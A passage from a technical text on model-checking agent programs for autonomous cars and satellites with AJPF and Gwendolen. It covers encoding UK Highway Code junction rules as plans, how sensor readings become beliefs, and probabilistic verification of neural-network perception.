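This version holds by the same hand analysis. If the designers wanted the agent to enforce the limit, the earlier property is right and the plan's guard needs another condition. A model checker can find the run that violates that property, but the designers have to decide whether to change the property or the guard.

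### The cost of checking every input

Each yes-or-no percept doubles the number of combinations the environment can supply, so n independent percepts give 2ⁿ combinations. The first car on the manual's motorway has two percepts, which give 4 combinations, and the single-lane cruise-control agent has four, which give 16. Dennis and colleagues list seven percepts for the lane-changing version, which give 128. Twenty percepts would give more than a million.

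These figures are for a single draw. Over three draws, the single-lane agent could receive 4,096 different sequences of inputs. Many of these lead to the same states, which the model checker explores only once, but the number of states to explore still grows quickly, and it grows faster when percepts have several possible values.

Dennis and colleagues give timings for agents that control satellites in formation, each with three thrusters that may break, but not for the cruise-control agent. The state counts in the table are for the program and the automaton combined.

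| Check | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster can fail | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail, repairs assumed to work | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, all three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader of four satellites, one formation | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites, changing formation | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The time depends on more than the number of states. The leader's check with 3,333 states took nearly as long as a check with five times as many. Dennis and colleagues explain that some states take much longer to generate than others, especially when the agent must do a lot of logical inference. The properties being checked also add to the time. Dennis and colleagues wanted to check the repair property with all three thrusters able to fail, but the extra conditions made the automaton too large to build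 in a reasonable time, so they allowed only one to fail.

These old measurements come from a laptop running Mac OS X 10.7.5, released in 2012. The manual includes output from later runs, including one from March 2023 in which AJPF found 2,055 new states in 14 seconds. The much higher apparent speed of that run is little guide to how quickly AJPF would check a vehicle agent today, because the program is a small tutorial example with two robots and the count may not be of the same kind of state.

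Dennis reports that AJPF spends most of its time generating the program's states, so passing the result to a faster model checker often saves little time. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which compares several ways of checking BDI programs, notes that MCAPL explores the whole state space again for each property.

Checking agents separately can avoid a search through every combination of their states. Dennis and colleagues describe two rescue robots, one that searches for people and one that lifts rubble. They check each robot on its own, with random messages standing in for the other. The searcher sends a message if it finds someone, and the lifter frees the person if it receives such a message. Assuming that messages always arrive, the lifter will therefore eventually believe the person is free whenever the searcher has found someone.

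### Errors that testing had missed

The satellite study is also the best evidence in this work that the search is worth the effort, because the team wrote and tested the program before trying to verify it. They tested it in simulation, with a "gremlin" agent that introduced hardware failures at chosen points, and on physical equipment, where they pushed the satellites off course by hand.

Model checking then exposed situations that the program did not handle, and the team added plans for them. In one, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when it learned that a thruster had just broken. In another, it had repaired a thruster and then received a report that the same thruster was broken again. These faults depend on information changing very quickly or in an unexpected order. A tester who introduces one failure and watches the recovery is unlikely to find them, but a random environment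 routinely produces such sequences. Dennis and colleagues don't say how many errors they found or how long the earlier testing took, so we can't tell from the study how model checking compares with a more thorough set of tests.

### Whether a guarantee about beliefs is enough

The acceleration property concerns the agent's beliefs, so proving it does not rule out collisions. If a faulty sensor always reports `safe`, the agent can satisfy the property while the car drives into the vehicle in front. The property is easier to prove than freedom from collisions because it is a much weaker claim, and a careless reader could easily confuse the two.

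Dennis and colleagues reply by comparing the agent to a human operator, whose decisions people judge by the information available at the time. If an instrument misleads a competent pilot, investigators look for the fault in the instrument. A belief-based property applies the same standard to the agent.

The comparison with a human driver is a good one, but it supports a broader requirement than the acceleration property. People also expect a driver to look properly, clean the windscreen and be suspicious of a gauge that never moves. The cruise-control agent has no plans for these and accepts `safe` when it arrives. An agent could have such plans, and AJPF could check them, but the acceleration property doesn't cover them.

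Dennis and colleagues also argue that nobody can model the real world completely, so any proof about the whole system, such as that a car will never crash, rests on assumptions about roads, sensors and other drivers. In a large model, these assumptions may be hidden in the code, where even the modellers can overlook them. The researchers would rather prove less about the agent and state the assumptions separately.

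The searching robot illustrates this. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square of the grid. The conclusion that it will actually find the human rests on three added environment assumptions, which are explicit statements about the sensors, the motors or the world. The assumptions are that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square, that it is always right about which square it is in, and that the human stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the human and the robot could keep missing each other. If the human happened never to move in a simulation, a reader might not notice that the result depended on this assumption.

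This is the stronger of the two arguments, but the method makes some assumptions easier to see than others. The rule that percepts change only after an action is part of the Java environment and does not appear in the formula. The decision to let only one thruster fail appears in a table of inputs beside the result. Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs the description of the environment as well as the formula. Someone also has to check that the stated assumptions are true, for example by testing the sensor.

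The separation can save work when the system changes. Programmers have to run AJPF again if they alter the agent's plans, but engineers who learn something new about a sensor can revise the assumption about it and work out what now follows without repeating the search.

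## Road rules written as agent plans

The acceleration property came from an engineering analysis of safe following distances. A car on a public road must also obey traffic law, and many traffic rules are structured roughly like plans: in a given situation, if some condition holds, the driver should do a certain thing. Researchers have therefore written parts of the UK Highway Code as Gwendolen plans and checked them with AJPF. Translating the legal text into plans is harder than checking them, and a model checker won't catch every translation mistake.

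### Keeping left and overtaking on the right

Dennis and colleagues wrote a second version of the cruise-control agent for a motorway with several lanes. It follows the British rule that a car drives in the leftmost lane unless it is overtaking, and overtakes on the right. The agent stores its two modes as the beliefs `moving_left` and `overtaking`. While moving left, it has the achieve goal `in_leftmost_lane`. If it comes to believe there is a car ahead in its lane, and it is not in the rightmost lane, it switches to overtaking and adopts the goal `overtaken`. After the switch, it drops the goal of moving left.

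The main plans for the two goals are as follows.

| Goal | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| `in_leftmost_lane` | Believes `moving_left` and `safe_left`, but not `car_ahead_in_left_lane` | Lock, clear `changed_lane`, send `change_left`, unlock, wait for `changed_lane` |
| `in_leftmost_lane` | Believes `moving_left` but not `safe_left` | Wait for `safe_left` |
| `in_leftmost_lane` | Believes `moving_left` and `car_ahead_in_left_lane` | Wait for `clear_left` |
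| `overtaken` | Believes `overtaking`, `safe_right` and `car_ahead_in_lane`, but not `in_rightmost_lane` | Lock, clear `changed_lane`, send `change_right`, unlock, wait for `changed_lane`, record `overtaken` |
| `overtaken` | As above, but does not believe `safe_right` | Wait for `safe_right` |
| `overtaken` | Believes `overtaking`, and either believes `in_rightmost_lane` or does not believe `car_ahead_in_lane` | Switch to moving left |

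The plan that waits for `clear_left` stops the car from pulling in behind a slower vehicle that it would immediately have to overtake. The abstraction engine, which is outside the agent, makes part of this judgement: it determines which cars are worth overtaking, and the percept `car_ahead_in_lane` refers only to those.

Dennis and colleagues report that AJPF verified the following property, with the percepts free to arrive in any order:

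□ (A change_right → B safe_right) ∧ □ (A change_left → B safe_left)

The agent changes lane only if it believes that the move is safe. This property doesn't require the agent to keep left, so an agent that pulled out on an empty road, or never came back after overtaking, would satisfy it. A property closer to the Highway Code would be □ (A change_right → B car_ahead_in_lane). The guard for `change_right` contains that condition, but Dennis and colleagues don't report checking it.

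The lane-change property is also harder to confirm by reading the program than the acceleration property was. `accelerate` was always the first step of a plan, but the lane-change command is the third, after the lock and the clearing of `changed_lane`. The agent still perceives during a lock, so it could lose `safe_right` after the interpreter tested the guard and still send `change_right`. AJPF found no such run, so the percepts presumably stayed fixed during the locked steps of the check, but they might change on a real road. The interval between the test and the command is probably very short, but a cautious programmer could remove it by clearing `changed_lane` in an earlier plan, so that the command came first.

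### Rule 170 as five plans

In *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher started with rule 170, the first of the Highway Code's 14 rules on road junctions. In the version they used, drivers should watch out for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and look all around before emerging. The rule continues: "Do not cross or join a road until there is a safe gap".

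They first wrote the rule in temporal logic, using a small vocabulary of actions and objects. In slightly tidied notation, the formula is:

□ (watch(AV, JC, RU) U (¬cross(RU, JC) ∧ exists(SG, JC))) → ◇ enter(AV, JC)

AV is the autonomous vehicle, JC is the junction, RU is a road user, SG is a safe gap, and U means "until". The vehicle watches for road users until nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, and at some point it enters the junction.

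To turn the formula into plans, they made entering the junction the goal and took the actions in order. Each action becomes the body of a plan, and whatever the agent learns from it becomes part of the guard for the next. The result is five plans, all triggered by the same goal:

1. If the agent believes there is a place to watch, it watches.
2. If it believes it is at the junction, it checks whether anyone is crossing.
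3. If it is at the junction and believes there is a road user, it waits, gives way and checks again.
4. If it is at the junction and believes there is no road user, it checks for a safe gap.
5. If it also believes there is a safe gap, it enters.

Only the guards determine which of these plans applies. The second plan's guard requires only that the agent be at the junction, which is also part of the guard for every later plan. By default, Gwendolen selects the first applicable plan in the file, so an agent running the printed code would never select a plan after the second and would never enter the junction. Listing the plans in the opposite order would fix this.

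Alves and colleagues presented the code as a fragment of ongoing work and had not yet verified it, so the slip itself matters little. But checking the safety property they proposed would not have exposed it. The property requires that the car not enter the junction while someone is crossing or there is no safe gap, and an agent that never enters satisfies it. Finding the fault would also require checking a progress property, such as that the car eventually enters if the junction eventually clears.

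### The 2021 agent and its two levels of checking

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, replaced this program with one that responds to each new piece of information. They also added two more rules. Rule 171 requires a driver to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. Under rule 172, a driver emerging across broken white lines must give way to traffic on the main road. These are the plans that matter most at a stop sign:

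| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a stop sign | Believes there is a sign at that position | Record `stopped`, adopt the goal for rules 170 and 171 |
| New goal for rules 170 and 171 | Believes it is at the junction and `stopped`, and knows where to watch | `watch` |
| Gets the result of watching | Believes `road_user` | Record `busy_roadjunction`, then `wait` |
| Gets the result of watching | Believes `no_road_user` | Record `free_roadjunction`, then `check_safe_gap` |
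| Gains belief `safe_gap` | Believes `no_road_user` | `enter` |
| Gains belief `no_safe_gap` | Believes `no_road_user` | `checking` (look for a gap again) |
| Gets the result of looking again | Believes `new_safe_gap` and `no_road_user` | `enter` |

A give-way sign leads to a different goal, named after rules 170 and 172. An investigator could therefore tell from a log which rule the agent was applying when it entered the junction. Alves and colleagues claim this as one of the main benefits of the design.

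However, the agent can hold these beliefs without having done what their names describe. When it sees a stop sign, it records `stopped` but sends no command to stop. At a give-way sign, it records `given_way` before it has looked for traffic. A property that defined compliance by these beliefs would therefore hold whatever the car was doing.

AJPF verified 12 properties of this program. The most useful is that the agent enters the junction only if it believes there is a safe gap and no road user. Others cover earlier steps, such as checking for a gap only if it does not believe the junction is busy. Each check took between 6 and 10 seconds and explored the same 703 new states. All the checks used one layout, a grid of nine cells with three road users, and the environment chose the sign, the road users' movements and the gap at random.

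Two of the 12 properties were supposed to show that the agent applies the right rule, and they show much less than that. The first is printed as follows, with the name of the goal shortened:

(B sign ∧ B stopped) → □ G enter_rules170_171

The whole formula has no "always" in front of it, so on the usual reading the condition on the left applies only to the first moment of the run. The agent has not yet recorded `stopped` at that moment, so the condition is false and the formula is true whatever the agent does next. The property for rule 172 has the same form. Adding "always" would not fix either property, because each would then require the agent to keep a perform goal for ever.

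In the 2021 paper, Alves and colleagues also checked the design before writing the program. They modelled the car, the junction, the sign, the road user and the gap as five timed automata, which are automata with clocks, and verified 18 properties of this model with UPPAAL, a model checker for such automata. Four of the properties concern time, for instance that the car watches for road users for no more than three time units. The Gwendolen program has no clock and could not express this. The Highway Code gives no time limits, since human readers take it for granted that waiting at a junction should last a reasonable time, so the modellers had to choose the numbers themselves.

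The design model can also express facts about the road. One property is that the car is never in the junction while a road user is crossing, where the crossing is an event in the model rather than a belief of the agent. This property still held with three road users. But the car in the model learns whether the junction is free directly from the environment, not through a fallible sensor, so its belief about the junction is always correct.

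A result at one level also does not carry over to the other. Alves and colleagues list by hand which element of the automaton corresponds to which part of the program, and describe the two stages as loosely coupled. They do not prove that the program behaves like the model, and nothing in the program corresponds to the time limits. They also state that the agent has no driving component. They do not verify the car's speed or trajectory, or that it avoids collisions. They treat the agent's command to enter the junction as entering it, and do not specify how the car crosses.

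### One rule written three ways

The part of rule 170 about joining a road can be written at three levels. In the legal text, a driver should not cross or join a road until there is a safe gap large enough to do so safely, and must let pedestrians who have started to cross go first. As a formula over facts on the road, this becomes:

□ (enter → (gap_is_safe ∧ ¬someone_crossing))

Over the agent's beliefs, it becomes the property that AJPF verified:

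□ (A enter → ((B safe_gap ∨ B new_safe_gap) ∧ B no_road_user))

The formula in Alves and colleagues' 2021 paper differs from the version over road facts. If the car has watched, nobody is crossing and there is a gap, their formula requires the gap to stay open and the crossing to stay clear until the car enters. This does not forbid entering without a gap, because the formula holds trivially when there is no gap. The formula becomes false if another driver closes the gap while the car is waiting, even though the car has done nothing wrong. These weaknesses do not undermine the results above, because Alves and colleagues used their formulas as a guide for building the model and the agent, and checked other properties.

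The following invented run satisfies the formula over beliefs but violates the formula over road facts. The car is turning into a side road. As in the published program, the agent first looks for road users and then keeps checking for a gap.

| Step | On the road | New percept | Agent's beliefs | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody crossing, traffic too close | `no_road_user` | No road user | `check_safe_gap` |
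| 2 | Nobody crossing, traffic too close | `no_safe_gap` | No road user, no safe gap | `checking` |
| 3 | A pedestrian starts to cross, traffic clears | `new_safe_gap` | No road user, new safe gap | `enter` |

At step 3 the agent holds every belief the formula requires, yet the car turns into the path of a pedestrian. Each percept was accurate when it arrived, but the belief about pedestrians was out of date by the time the agent used it. This run cannot occur in the environment that AJPF searched, because there a road user appears only when the agent watches for one. Updating the percept continuously, or programming the agent to watch again after finding a gap, could reduce the danger, but some delay between looking and moving would remain.

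A car can comply with a rule in at least three senses: according to its agent's beliefs, physically, and legally. A car that rolls past a stop sign on an empty road has a safe gap and endangers nobody, but it still breaks rule 171. The Highway Code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice that a court may take into account. Rule 171 uses "must", while the advice in rule 170 to watch out for road users uses "should". The temporal formulas treat both as requirements.

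Since a 2022 revision of the Highway Code, drivers should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross as well as to those already crossing. The 2021 agent has no belief about waiting pedestrians, so it would need a new percept and new guards. The old proofs would still be valid, but only for the earlier rule.

### Who decides what a safe gap is

"Safe gap" is the vaguest term in these rules, and the agent's programmers did not have to define it. In the Gwendolen program it is a percept that is either present or absent, and during a check the environment supplies it at random. This is a reasonable way to verify the agent because the proof then holds however the term is defined. In a working car, whoever writes the perception software would have to choose the distance or time that counts as safe. That engineer could settle a question of traffic law by setting a threshold, and a regulator would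 not learn of the choice from a proof about the agent.

The formal vocabulary hides some of these choices. To keep the language simple, Alves and colleagues' first paper on the junction rules used a single object, SG, for both a gap in traffic and any situation where a car must take extra care, such as crossing a box junction or waiting to turn. But a pedestrian near the kerb and a lorry on the main road require different judgements.

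The UK Law Commission's 2019 summary of responses to a consultation on automated vehicles discussed a forum that would interpret indeterminate terms and suggest additions to the Highway Code where rules conflict. The summary notes that drivers often settle conflicts by communicating, for instance by waving another car through. It also calls it unrealistic to expect developers to prescribe a vehicle's behaviour for every scenario in advance. A set of agent plans does prescribe behaviour in advance for the situations it covers. This is a reason for a public body to settle the terms and priorities, because otherwise each developer will settle them separately in code.

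Exceptions create a similar problem when they apply only if a collision might otherwise occur. At an amber light, for example, a driver may continue if stopping could cause a collision. A programmer can write the exception into a guard, but the agent then needs a percept for "possible collision", which is another prediction made outside the agent. Rules may also overlap, as rules 175 and 176 on traffic lights do. Alves and colleagues suggest merging these two into one rule for a digital version of the Code.

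When two plans do apply at once, their order in the file may determine which one the agent selects, as the emergency agents show most clearly. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, wrote a taxi agent that drives around a grid with fixed obstacles. If a crash is unavoidable, the agent picks the obstacle that will do the least damage to the vehicle, without considering harm to people. Verification with AJPF confirmed that it picks this obstacle in a layout with one ride and three obstacles.

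Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020) took a different view of the same emergency in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They noted that the right choice between dangerous options is still debated, and that in some countries it may be illegal for an algorithm to fix that choice in advance. Their agent therefore hands control to the human if the human is ready, and otherwise sounds an alarm and brakes. In a harsh environment, such as an icy patch of road, it also hands over control if it can, and otherwise sounds an alarm and slows down.

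Suppose the car meets an unavoidable obstacle on ice and the human is not ready. Both emergency plans apply. Alves and colleagues explain that the agent selects the obstacle plan because it comes first in the program, so the car brakes. But one of their properties requires the agent to slow down whenever the environment is harsh and the human is not ready, with no exception for obstacles. `slow_speed` and `brakes` are different actions in the program, so the property, read literally, is false in this case. Either the property needs an exception or the programmer has to rule out the combination. The order of the two plans also decides whether the car brakes hard on ice, which is a question for people who know about tyres and road safety.

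Other logics make the priorities between rules explicit. Alves and colleagues report that Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded an Australian overtaking rule in defeasible deontic logic, which has operators for permission and prohibition and lets a stronger rule override a weaker one. Bhuiyan's team compared the encoded rule with driving behaviour in 24 simulator experiments. The written priorities may be wrong, but a lawyer can read and dispute them. Alves and Schwammberger propose keeping the rules as timed automata, which existing model checkers can analyse, and envisage using the automata to verify Gwendolen agents.

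### Checking the trajectory instead

A rule can also be formalised without mentioning an agent. The formula refers to the positions and speeds of vehicles over time, and a program evaluates it on a recorded or simulated drive. Alves and colleagues cite two examples. Rizaldi and colleagues formalised German overtaking rules in temporal logic, proved theorems about safe distance with the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, and monitored a vehicle against a formalised rule. Pek and colleagues expressed the safe distance for lane changes under the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, as algebraic equations and applied these to recorded traffic from a US highway.

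This approach would find the fault in the run with the pedestrian, because the trajectory shows the car in the pedestrian's path regardless of what the agent believed. It would also catch a car that received the right command but braked too late. It applies to any vehicle, including one driven by a neural network or a person, because it needs only the motion.

The analyst has to give "safe gap" a numerical meaning before the program can return a verdict. The threshold may be wrong, but because it is written down, others can criticise it. The recording must also contain the relevant facts. A log of vehicle positions cannot reveal a breach involving a pedestrian whom no sensor detected. Even with perfect data, the result covers only recorded or simulated drives, whereas AJPF covers every sequence of percepts its environment allows.

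A trajectory also reveals little about why a rule was broken. If a car enters a junction without a safe gap, the agent may have had a bad plan, which requires a change to the program, or it may have chosen correctly on a false belief, which requires a change to the sensing. An engineer who also has the agent's log can compare what the agent believed when the car entered with what was on the road.

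## How sensor readings become beliefs

When an agent's log does not match what was on the road, the error arose somewhere between the road and the agent's beliefs. In the cruise-control system, the last step between the two is the abstraction engine, which turns continuous sensor readings into percepts. Dennis and colleagues wrote it as a second small program in their variant of Gwendolen, but intended to replace it with software designed for data streams.

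### The eight input rules

The engine and the agent share a set of beliefs. The engine adds and removes beliefs, and the agent reads the changes when it perceives. Eight rules handle all the sensor input.

| Reading | Condition | Change to the shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-gap signal appears | `safe` is absent | Add `safe` |
| Safe-gap signal disappears | `safe` is present | Remove `safe` |
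| New speed reading | Above the stored limit, and `at_speed_limit` is absent | Add `at_speed_limit` |
| New speed reading | Below the stored limit, and `at_speed_limit` is present | Remove `at_speed_limit` |
| Accelerator reading appears | None | Add `driver_accelerates` |
| Accelerator reading disappears | None | Remove `driver_accelerates` |
| Brake reading appears | None | Add `driver_brakes` |
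| Brake reading disappears | None | Remove `driver_brakes` |

The test simulation calculates whether the gap is safe and sends the engine a yes or no, which the engine passes on. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the engine's code how large a safe gap is.

The pedal rules don't depend on how hard the driver is pressing, so if a sensor reported a pressure of zero instead of withdrawing its reading, the agent would believe that the driver was using the pedal.

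A change in brake pressure could also make the agent drop a belief that is still true. If the driver presses the brake harder, the old reading may disappear just as the new one appears. If the interpreter handles the disappearance last, it will remove `driver_brakes` while the driver's foot is still down. The agent may then believe `can_accelerate` and send `accelerate` against the driver's wishes. Whether this can happen depends on how the car reports pressure and on the order in which the interpreter handles the two events. A guard on the removal rule requiring that no brake reading remains would prevent it. The acceleration property would hold with or without the guard, because it doesn't refer to the driver.

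### What `at_speed_limit` means

The rule that adds this belief looks like this in the program:

`+speed(S) : {B speed_limit(Y), ~B at_speed_limit, Y < S} ← +Σ(at_speed_limit)`

S is the measured speed, Y is the stored limit, and `+Σ` adds an entry to the shared beliefs. The removal rule has `S < Y` and `-Σ` instead. Neither rule applies when the two speeds are equal, so the belief does not change. With a limit of 70 mph, a car that speeds up and slows down again produces the following sequence.

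| Speed reading | Agent believes `at_speed_limit` |
|---|---|
| 69 | No |
| 70 | No |
| 71 | Yes |
| 70 | Yes |
| 69 | No |

Despite its name, the belief means that the car is above the limit of 70. At exactly 70, it depends on whether the car was last above or below the limit. Precise readings will rarely equal the limit, but a sensor that rounds to whole numbers will often report 70. The agent's goal then remains unmet, and the agent keeps requesting acceleration, until the reading reaches 71.

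This also affects properties that contain the belief. "The agent never accelerates while believing it is at the speed limit" allows accelerating at 70 if the car has reached 70 from below, although it seems to rule this out.

Both speed rules need a stored limit. Without one, the agent never comes to believe `at_speed_limit`, and it keeps trying to accelerate whenever the gap is safe and the driver is off the pedals. Unlike a missing `safe`, which makes the agent cautious, a missing limit removes a check on its speed. Only a new speed reading triggers the rules, so when the limit drops from 70 to 50, the belief doesn't change until the next reading arrives.

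### Reading the possible percepts off the code

A verifier identifies what the agent might perceive by searching the engine's code for `+Σ` and `-Σ`. In the single-lane program, this gives the four percepts that AJPF supplied at random. The search ignores the conditions for adding or removing each percept, so the proof holds whatever the thresholds are, even if someone entered the speed limit as 700.

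The satellite program was harder to analyse because its percepts have parameters, such as which thruster is broken or which of eight positions the satellite is close to. One parameter was the name of a flight plan that another component generated during operation, so the verifiers could not list its values. They used a single placeholder in place of the name, because the agent only passes it on and never examines it.

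The part of the engine that carries out commands changes some of the satellite's shared beliefs. After switching a thruster to its other fuel line, the engine waits and then removes the belief that the thruster is broken, without first checking the pressure. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores the belief. A verifier who searched only the sensor rules would miss this removal.

Agents also receive messages as inputs. A separate agent assigns the satellites their positions in a formation. It controls no physical system directly and has no abstraction engine, so Dennis and colleagues derive its possible inputs from the messages in the other agents' code. They point out that this leaves out corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents.

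If the list is incomplete, the modelled environment no longer over-approximates the real one, and AJPF may verify a property that the agent can violate on the road. Suppose a programmer types `accelerate` instead of `brake` in the plan that responds to the driver's braking, and `driver_brakes` is missing from the list. AJPF never triggers the faulty plan, so it confirms that the agent accelerates only when it believes `safe`. On the road, a driver who brakes because the gap is too small triggers the plan, and the agent accelerates. The researchers compiled their lists by hand and wanted to automate the work so that nobody could overlook an input.

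### False beliefs that leave the proof standing

Even with a complete list, the agent may hold false beliefs. AJPF's result survives them because it never depended on the beliefs being true.

A biased sensor is the simplest cause of a false belief. Suppose the limit is 70 mph and the speed sensor reads 3 mph too low. At a true speed of 72 mph the reading is 69, so the agent believes it is below the limit and may accelerate. It gains the belief `at_speed_limit` only once the true speed passes 73 mph.

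Old data has a similar effect. Suppose `safe` requires a gap of at least 50 metres and the car is closing on a lorry at 15 metres per second. If the latest distance reading is 0.4 seconds old, the gap has since shrunk by 6 metres. A reading of 53 metres then produces the belief `safe` when the true gap is 47 metres.

The stored speed limit may also be wrong, even when the sensors are accurate. If roadworks have reduced the limit to 50 but the map still has 70, an agent driving at 60 will accelerate, believing that it is within the law.

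A threshold may also be wrong. The satellite's abstraction engine reports a thruster as broken when the pressure in its output fuel line falls below 1. Elsewhere, Dennis and colleagues give 65.3 as an example fuel pressure. If that is a typical value in the same units, a line could lose 98% of its pressure before the agent was notified of a fault.

Finally, an agent can repeatedly add and remove a belief when readings hover around its threshold. At a constant true speed of 70, a sensor with a small random error might report 70.2, then 69.8, then 70.2 again, and the agent would alternate between `maintain_speed` and `accelerate`. The usual remedy is to use two separate thresholds, for example by adding the belief above 70 and removing it below 68. The belief then changes less often, but it may persist at 68.5, so it no longer means that the latest reading was above 70.

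### From belief to fact

To turn a result about beliefs into one about the road, someone has to add an assumption that the relevant belief is correct. For the acceleration property, the argument has two premises:

□ (A accelerate → B safe)

□ (B safe → the gap is safe)

Together, the two premises imply that the agent accelerates only when the gap is safe. AJPF proved the first. The second is a claim about the sensors, the distance calculation and the delay between them, and the people who build those parts have to justify it.

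Dennis and colleagues give an example from the satellite study. AJPF proved that the satellite eventually believes it is maintaining its position in the middle of a line, provided that it always gets a flight plan when it asks for one and that the plan always works. To conclude that it really reaches the position, they add this assumption:

B maintaining(middle) → in_position(middle)

The printed assumption lacks an "always" at the front, which it needs because the satellite arrives some time after the start. The assumption also covers more than the sensor, because the agent records `maintaining` itself, after the engine reports that the satellite is close to its position and the agent sends the command to hold it there. For the assumption to hold, the position reading must be right, "close" must be close enough to count as in position, and the satellite must not have drifted since. The researchers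 leave these conditions to a separate analysis.

Some guards need the assumption in the other direction. The agent believes `can_accelerate` only if it does *not* believe `driver_brakes`. To conclude that the driver's foot is really off the brake, one needs:

□ (the driver brakes → B driver_brakes)

A sensor violates this assumption if it sometimes misses a press, but not if it sometimes reports a press that never happened, although such false reports slow the car unnecessarily. For `safe`, by contrast, a false report is dangerous and a missed one only causes delay. An engineer who knows only that a sensor is "99% accurate" can't tell whether it is good enough for either purpose, because that figure doesn't separate missed reports from false ones.

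### Contradictory percepts

The engine can report that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time, because the rules for each pedal don't check the other pedal.

AJPF checks this case too, so the result does not depend on the pedal sensors giving consistent readings. Excluding the case would save little, because 12 of the 16 combinations of percepts would remain.

Verifiers can also easily mistake compatible percepts for contradictory ones. In the lane-changing version, `in_leftmost_lane` and `in_rightmost_lane` are both true on a road with a single lane in each direction. A verifier who excluded the pair as impossible would leave the agent untested on such roads.

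The drawback is that some failures will depend on inputs that really are impossible. The programmer can then add a plan for the combination, or make its absence an explicit condition of the property:

□ ¬(B driver_accelerates ∧ B driver_brakes) → the original property

### Percepts from a neural network

In the test simulation, the software had the exact position of every car. A real car might use a neural network to find the vehicle in front in a camera image. If the network misses it, the software that measures the distance to detected vehicles will have nothing to measure and may well report `safe`. The agent is cautious when `safe` is missing, but here it receives a false `safe`.

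The architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues propose limits what a network decides, but not how often the network is wrong. The architecture does store the raw sensor data alongside the beliefs the agent formed from them, so an investigator could find the image that led to a false belief.

One response is to work out how accurate perception has to be. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes "perception contracts", which are bounds on estimation error that are tight enough to prove the whole system safe. A contract might require the estimated gap to be within two metres of the true one. This is more realistic than assuming that every belief is true, and it gives developers of the perception network a target. But a network that usually meets the bound still breaks it sometimes. *Scenario-based Compositional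 Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that a contract gives no measure of safety when that happens.

The alternative is to measure the network's errors and include them in the model. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The image network YOLO11 reports whether the obstacle is there, so its output is much like a percept. If it reports an obstacle, a controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking based on the distance and speed. Otherwise, the car does not brake.

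They built the model of the network in three steps:

1. They divided the distance to the obstacle into intervals, or bins.
2. For each bin, they counted how often the network detected the obstacle and calculated a confidence interval for the true rate. To be 95% confident about 40 bins at once, for example, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.875%.
3. They widened each interval, because the network may do better at the near end of a bin than at the far end. They estimated the difference by fitting a smooth curve to all the data.

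They then combined this with a model of the car and its controller, and used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the lowest and highest chance the intervals allow of avoiding a collision.

To test the method, they ran the car in the driving simulator CARLA. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at 6 metres per second. Separately, they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times. This gives a crash probability of between 62% and 70%, with 95% confidence. The braking system was clearly poor, but the aim was to predict its safety correctly. The range from the full method contained the measured result for every bin width they tried. The range from an earlier method, which used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals, never did. Without the third step, the method worked only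 for narrow bins.

The guarantee depends on the fitted curve capturing how much detection varies within a bin, which Cleaveland and colleagues report it largely did in their tests. The confidence intervals also treat the images as independent, although each approach supplied about 360 of them and neighbouring images must look very alike. The model also assumes that the chance of detection depends only on the car's current state, not on earlier detections. But a network that misses a dark car against a dark background will probably miss it in the next image too, and runs of misses cause crashes.

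Their controller is also much simpler than a BDI agent, because it has no memory. The cruise-control agent's next command depends on its stored beliefs, its goals and any half-finished plan, so a combined model would have to include these as well as the car's position and speed.

Error rates also depend on conditions. Watson and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The errors in the dark were systematic. For one true position, the network gave the right estimate for 125 images and the same wrong estimate for 765.

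Each lighting condition has its own model, built from a table comparing true positions with estimates. The models were used to calculate the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 time steps each. The probability that the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, is at least 90%.

| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of straying |
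|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One model for all images | 0.307 |

The single model gives a figure ten times too high for bright conditions and much too low for dark ones. An operator who relied on it might ban safe daytime operation or allow dangerous operation at dusk. However, these figures come directly from measured error rates without confidence intervals, a practice that failed in the braking study.

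The same team simulated a small racing car that estimates its position with a laser scanner. The worst-case probability of failure was 0.069 on a track of four right turns and 0.338 on one of four left turns. The team assumed the car always identifies its current type of segment correctly, so a real car might do worse.

All these results depend on the test data coming from an environment like the one where the vehicle will drive. Peper and colleagues add a stage to check this. They first build a model with intervals for the error rates, using data from one environment, and calculate a bound on the probability of failure. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there fall within the model's intervals. For example, one might be 90% confident that the model fits the new environment, and if it does, the system is safe at least 95% of the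 time. If the new environment is very different, the confidence drops, and the operator can see that the old bound may not apply.

They tested the method on a simulated waypoint-following task and on a standard benchmark in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill and a network estimates the car's position from images. They report that the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. The check takes place before deployment, so it can't detect fog that arrives during a drive.

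## How a chosen action becomes vehicle motion

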